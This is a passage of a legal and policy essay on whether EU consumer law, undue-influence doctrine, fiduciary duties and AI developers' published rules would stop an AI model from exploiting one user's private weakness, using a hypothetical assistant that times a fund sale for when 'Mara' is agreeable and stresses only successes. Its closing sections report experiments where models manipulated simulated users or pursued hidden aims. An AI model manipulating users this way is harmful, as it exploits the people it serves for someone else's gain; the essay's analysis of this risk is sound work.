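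Leaving out the size of the fund's losses would probably fail this test, because even a careful consumer needs to know them. Mentioning the 8 successes instead of the 2 failures is less clearly unfair, because the average consumer can subtract 8 from 10. However, the average consumer may be more fallible than that suggests. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. The case concerned a bank that offered people a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. The court didn't consider this unfair in every case, but it allowed authorities that had found such a practice unfair to require a reasonable pause between signing the two contracts, unless a milder remedy would be enough. A pause until the next morning would have helped Mara more than additional figures.

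The Dutch consumer regulator, the ACM, wants to go further and write into the legal definition of the average consumer that people have limited time and attention and often rely on mental shortcuts, Conventus Law reports. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, says no fundamental revision is needed and suggests clarifying the existing standard in line with recent court rulings. The Dutch proposal would make it easier to complain about the exploitation of biases that nearly everyone has. Neither proposal would do much about the exploitation of a habit peculiar to Mara, because both keep the average consumer as the standard.

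The law also lets courts consider the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that a vulnerable group must be clearly identifiable. If the company kept a list of users who agree to things at night, it would have identified the group itself and could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen their weakness. But if the assistant exploits late hours with Mara, guilt with the next user and flattery with a third, there may be no group whose average member a court could consider. This test becomes harder to apply as the assistant fits its influence more closely to one person, so it matters that the AI Act guidelines allow for considering a specific individual.

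### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the directive's substance and add new rules on digital practices. Before it can become law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that there is no timeline. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

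The proposal would keep the average-consumer test. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it rewords the test for vulnerable consumers. The directive refers to infirmity, age or credulity, while the new list includes disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. The new wording would help someone whose mother had just died, but it is doubtful that being tired at half past ten would count, since that happens to most people every day.

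Article 10 looks more promising. It would forbid traders from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this includes auditory interfaces, so the rule could plausibly reach a question an assistant asks aloud. Practices that would always be unfair include pre-ticked boxes, fake notifications and false claims about scarcity. These tricks work on nearly everybody, and an authority could find them by looking at the screen. But to show that the late question was manipulative under the general rule, the authority would have to look at Mara's file.

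The proposal is weaker where it deals directly with personal data. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. It leaves out a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the impact assessment's preferred option, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

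A separate rule on personalised prices would protect vulnerable adults as well as minors. Suppose an online shop charged Mara more after 10 p.m. because its software had learned that she accepts almost anything then. The shop might break this rule if her agreeableness counted as credulity. But the rule wouldn't apply if the shop timed its offer for that hour and charged her the ordinary price.

Article 26 covers AI agents that can make contracts for consumers. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, some or none. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), if an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever option they had chosen.

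That would have required Mara's assistant to disclose its commission, but the article excludes financial services. It would apply if the assistant were booking her a holiday. Even then, William Fry mentions no limit on when the agent may ask for confirmation, so a yes at half past ten might satisfy the rule.

### When trust shifts the burden of proof

Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can undo a transaction if one person obtained it by abusing another's trust. The person who complains must normally prove this, but the House of Lords explained in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001) that the burden can shift if she shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party over her affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court may then infer improper influence unless the other party produces evidence that she acted freely.

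In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), the Court of Appeal set aside an agreement in which Bundy, an elderly farmer, put up his farmhouse as security for the debts of his son's company. He had relied on the bank for advice for years, and a bank official brought the form to his home. The bank stood to gain from his signature, and nobody advised him to consult someone independent. The court didn't require him to prove that anyone had lied to him.

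The doctrine suits Mara because she wouldn't have to identify her weakness or meet the AI Act's standard of significant harm. She would have to show that she relied on the assistant for financial decisions, which her messages could prove. If she won, she would normally get her money out of the fund, whereas a fine would go to the state.

Her main difficulty would be showing that the transaction needs explaining. Many people put 20,000 euros into a fund, so her purchase is less obviously in need of explanation than a farmer's decision to risk his home for his son's business. The commission and the late hour make the purchase more suspicious, though she might not know about the commission either. If her contract were with a separate fund manager, she might also have to show that the manager knew, or should have suspected, that something was wrong. It is also unsettled whether trusting software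 counts as trusting the company behind it.

American law has a similar doctrine, though the rules on the burden of proof vary by state. One of the leading cases, *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), closely resembles Mara's. Police had arrested a California teacher, questioned him and released him on bail. He alleged that after he had been awake for 40 hours, his superintendent and principal came to his apartment and pressed him to resign immediately. The court allowed his case to proceed and listed common signs of excessive persuasion, including raising a matter at an unusual or inappropriate time, insisting on an immediate decision and leaving no chance to consult an adviser.

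The court accepted that a temporary weakness could matter even in someone who was legally competent. But it looked for several of these signs together, and a single polite question at half past ten shows only one of them. An assistant that knows Mara well enough doesn't need to insist, so the most effective exploitation may show the fewest signs of undue influence.

Some lawyers want a similar shift in the burden of proof in consumer law. Osborne Clarke discusses a proposal to reverse the burden when consumers would have disproportionate difficulty proving their case, partly because they can't see how an algorithm works or uses their data. A company would then need to keep records of why its assistant asked when it did, which smaller companies might struggle to afford. Limiting the rule to large transactions, or to cases where the assistant earns a commission, would reduce the cost.

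### Should an assistant be a fiduciary?

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act loyally for another person, as lawyers must for their clients and trustees for beneficiaries. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". He argues that people depend on these companies and reveal a great deal to them while knowing very little about how they operate, so the companies should not use what they learn to betray or manipulate their users.

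This would cover Mara's private weakness without defining vulnerability, because the test would be whether the company used information she had entrusted to it against her. The company could do that while telling her only true things, just as a lawyer can betray his client by choosing to tell her the true things that earn him a fee.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019, arguing that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users' interests. A doctor can be loyal to her patients because she earns money by treating them, but a platform that sells advertising earns more by keeping users on the site and learning about them. Khan and Pozen also thought that a vague promise of loyalty could distract from stronger measures, such as limiting that business model or breaking up dominant companies. Balkin's supporters can answer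 that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would please shareholders, so the law could require directors to put users first. That would resolve the legal conflict, but the company would still have a financial reason to do as little as it could get away with.

The objection about business models is weaker for assistants than for social networks. An assistant that handles a user's messages and money looks much more like an agent than a social network does, and human agents have owed fiduciary duties for centuries. If Mara pays a subscription for her assistant, the company can also make money by serving her. EU rules already impose similar duties on investment firms, which must act in their clients' best interests and check that the products they recommend are suitable. Whether those rules apply to Mara's assistant would depend on whether it was giving her investment advice in the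 legal sense.

Loyalty is also ambiguous. An assistant might believe it served Mara best by silently correcting her fear of losses. Fiduciary law can partly resolve this by requiring fiduciaries to tell people what they need to know and to get informed consent to conflicts of interest. But if Mara could give that consent at half past ten, a fiduciary duty would have the same gap as the confirmation rule in the Digital Fairness Act.

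### The developers' own rules

AI companies also write rules for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave. It allows Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It forbids persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

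This is the closest of the developers' rules to the vulnerability-exploitation account, and it also covers weaknesses that are particular to one person or that the person doesn't know about. It would forbid an assistant from choosing half past ten because Mara is agreeable then. It would probably also forbid choosing the 8 successes because she overrates losses. But it would allow the assistant to tell her about the withdrawal rules because she worries about her mother, since that appeal is accurate and relevant.

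The constitution also includes a version of the disclosure test, under which Claude should take it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. The test works only if the model recognises what it is doing. A model trained to ask late without ever representing the reason would have nothing to feel uncomfortable about disclosing. The honesty section, which thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, adds that Claude's position and influence differ from any human's in ways that make honesty even more important. Tarsney gives a similar reason for holding AI to a stricter standard than advertisers.

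OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and mention psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of doing so. Unlike Anthropic's wording, they don't single out psychological weaknesses. Citing only the successes fits "selective emphasis", and leaving out the size of the losses would also break a separate rule against withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. To be forbidden, the late question would have to count as psychological manipulation, which seems right but takes more interpretation.

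The words "of its own" could also matter. If a bank instructs its assistant to sell a fund, the agenda is the bank's, so the steering rule may not apply directly, although the honesty rules still would. Anthropic's constitution addresses this more explicitly. It lets companies that build products on Claude restrict what Claude does, but not turn it against users' basic interests or have it psychologically manipulate users against those interests.

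Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. One user's bad investment would fall far below that threshold. The framework could lead Google to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a very persuasive model, but it doesn't set rules for how an assistant treats an individual user.

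### Do the models follow the rules?

Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that doesn't show how often Claude exploits a user's weakness. Training can fail to instil a well-written rule, and a rule that works in ordinary conversations can still fail when a business customer has given the model a sales target.

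In experiments, models have behaved in ways their developers' rules seem to forbid. GPT-4o pursued harmful hidden aims when researchers told it to, and several more recent models used manipulative tactics on simulated users in the CogManip benchmark. These results don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers supplied the hidden aims. CogManip's list of manipulative strategies also doesn't exactly match either company's wording.

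The substitution test could show whether a rule against exploiting weaknesses works. For that, the assistant must have a real chance to break the rule during the test, for example because it is rewarded for completed sales. The auditor should test the finished product, with its memory and the bank's instructions, because software outside the language model may schedule the questions. The product could then still ask Mara at half past ten, even if the model followed its developer's rules perfectly.
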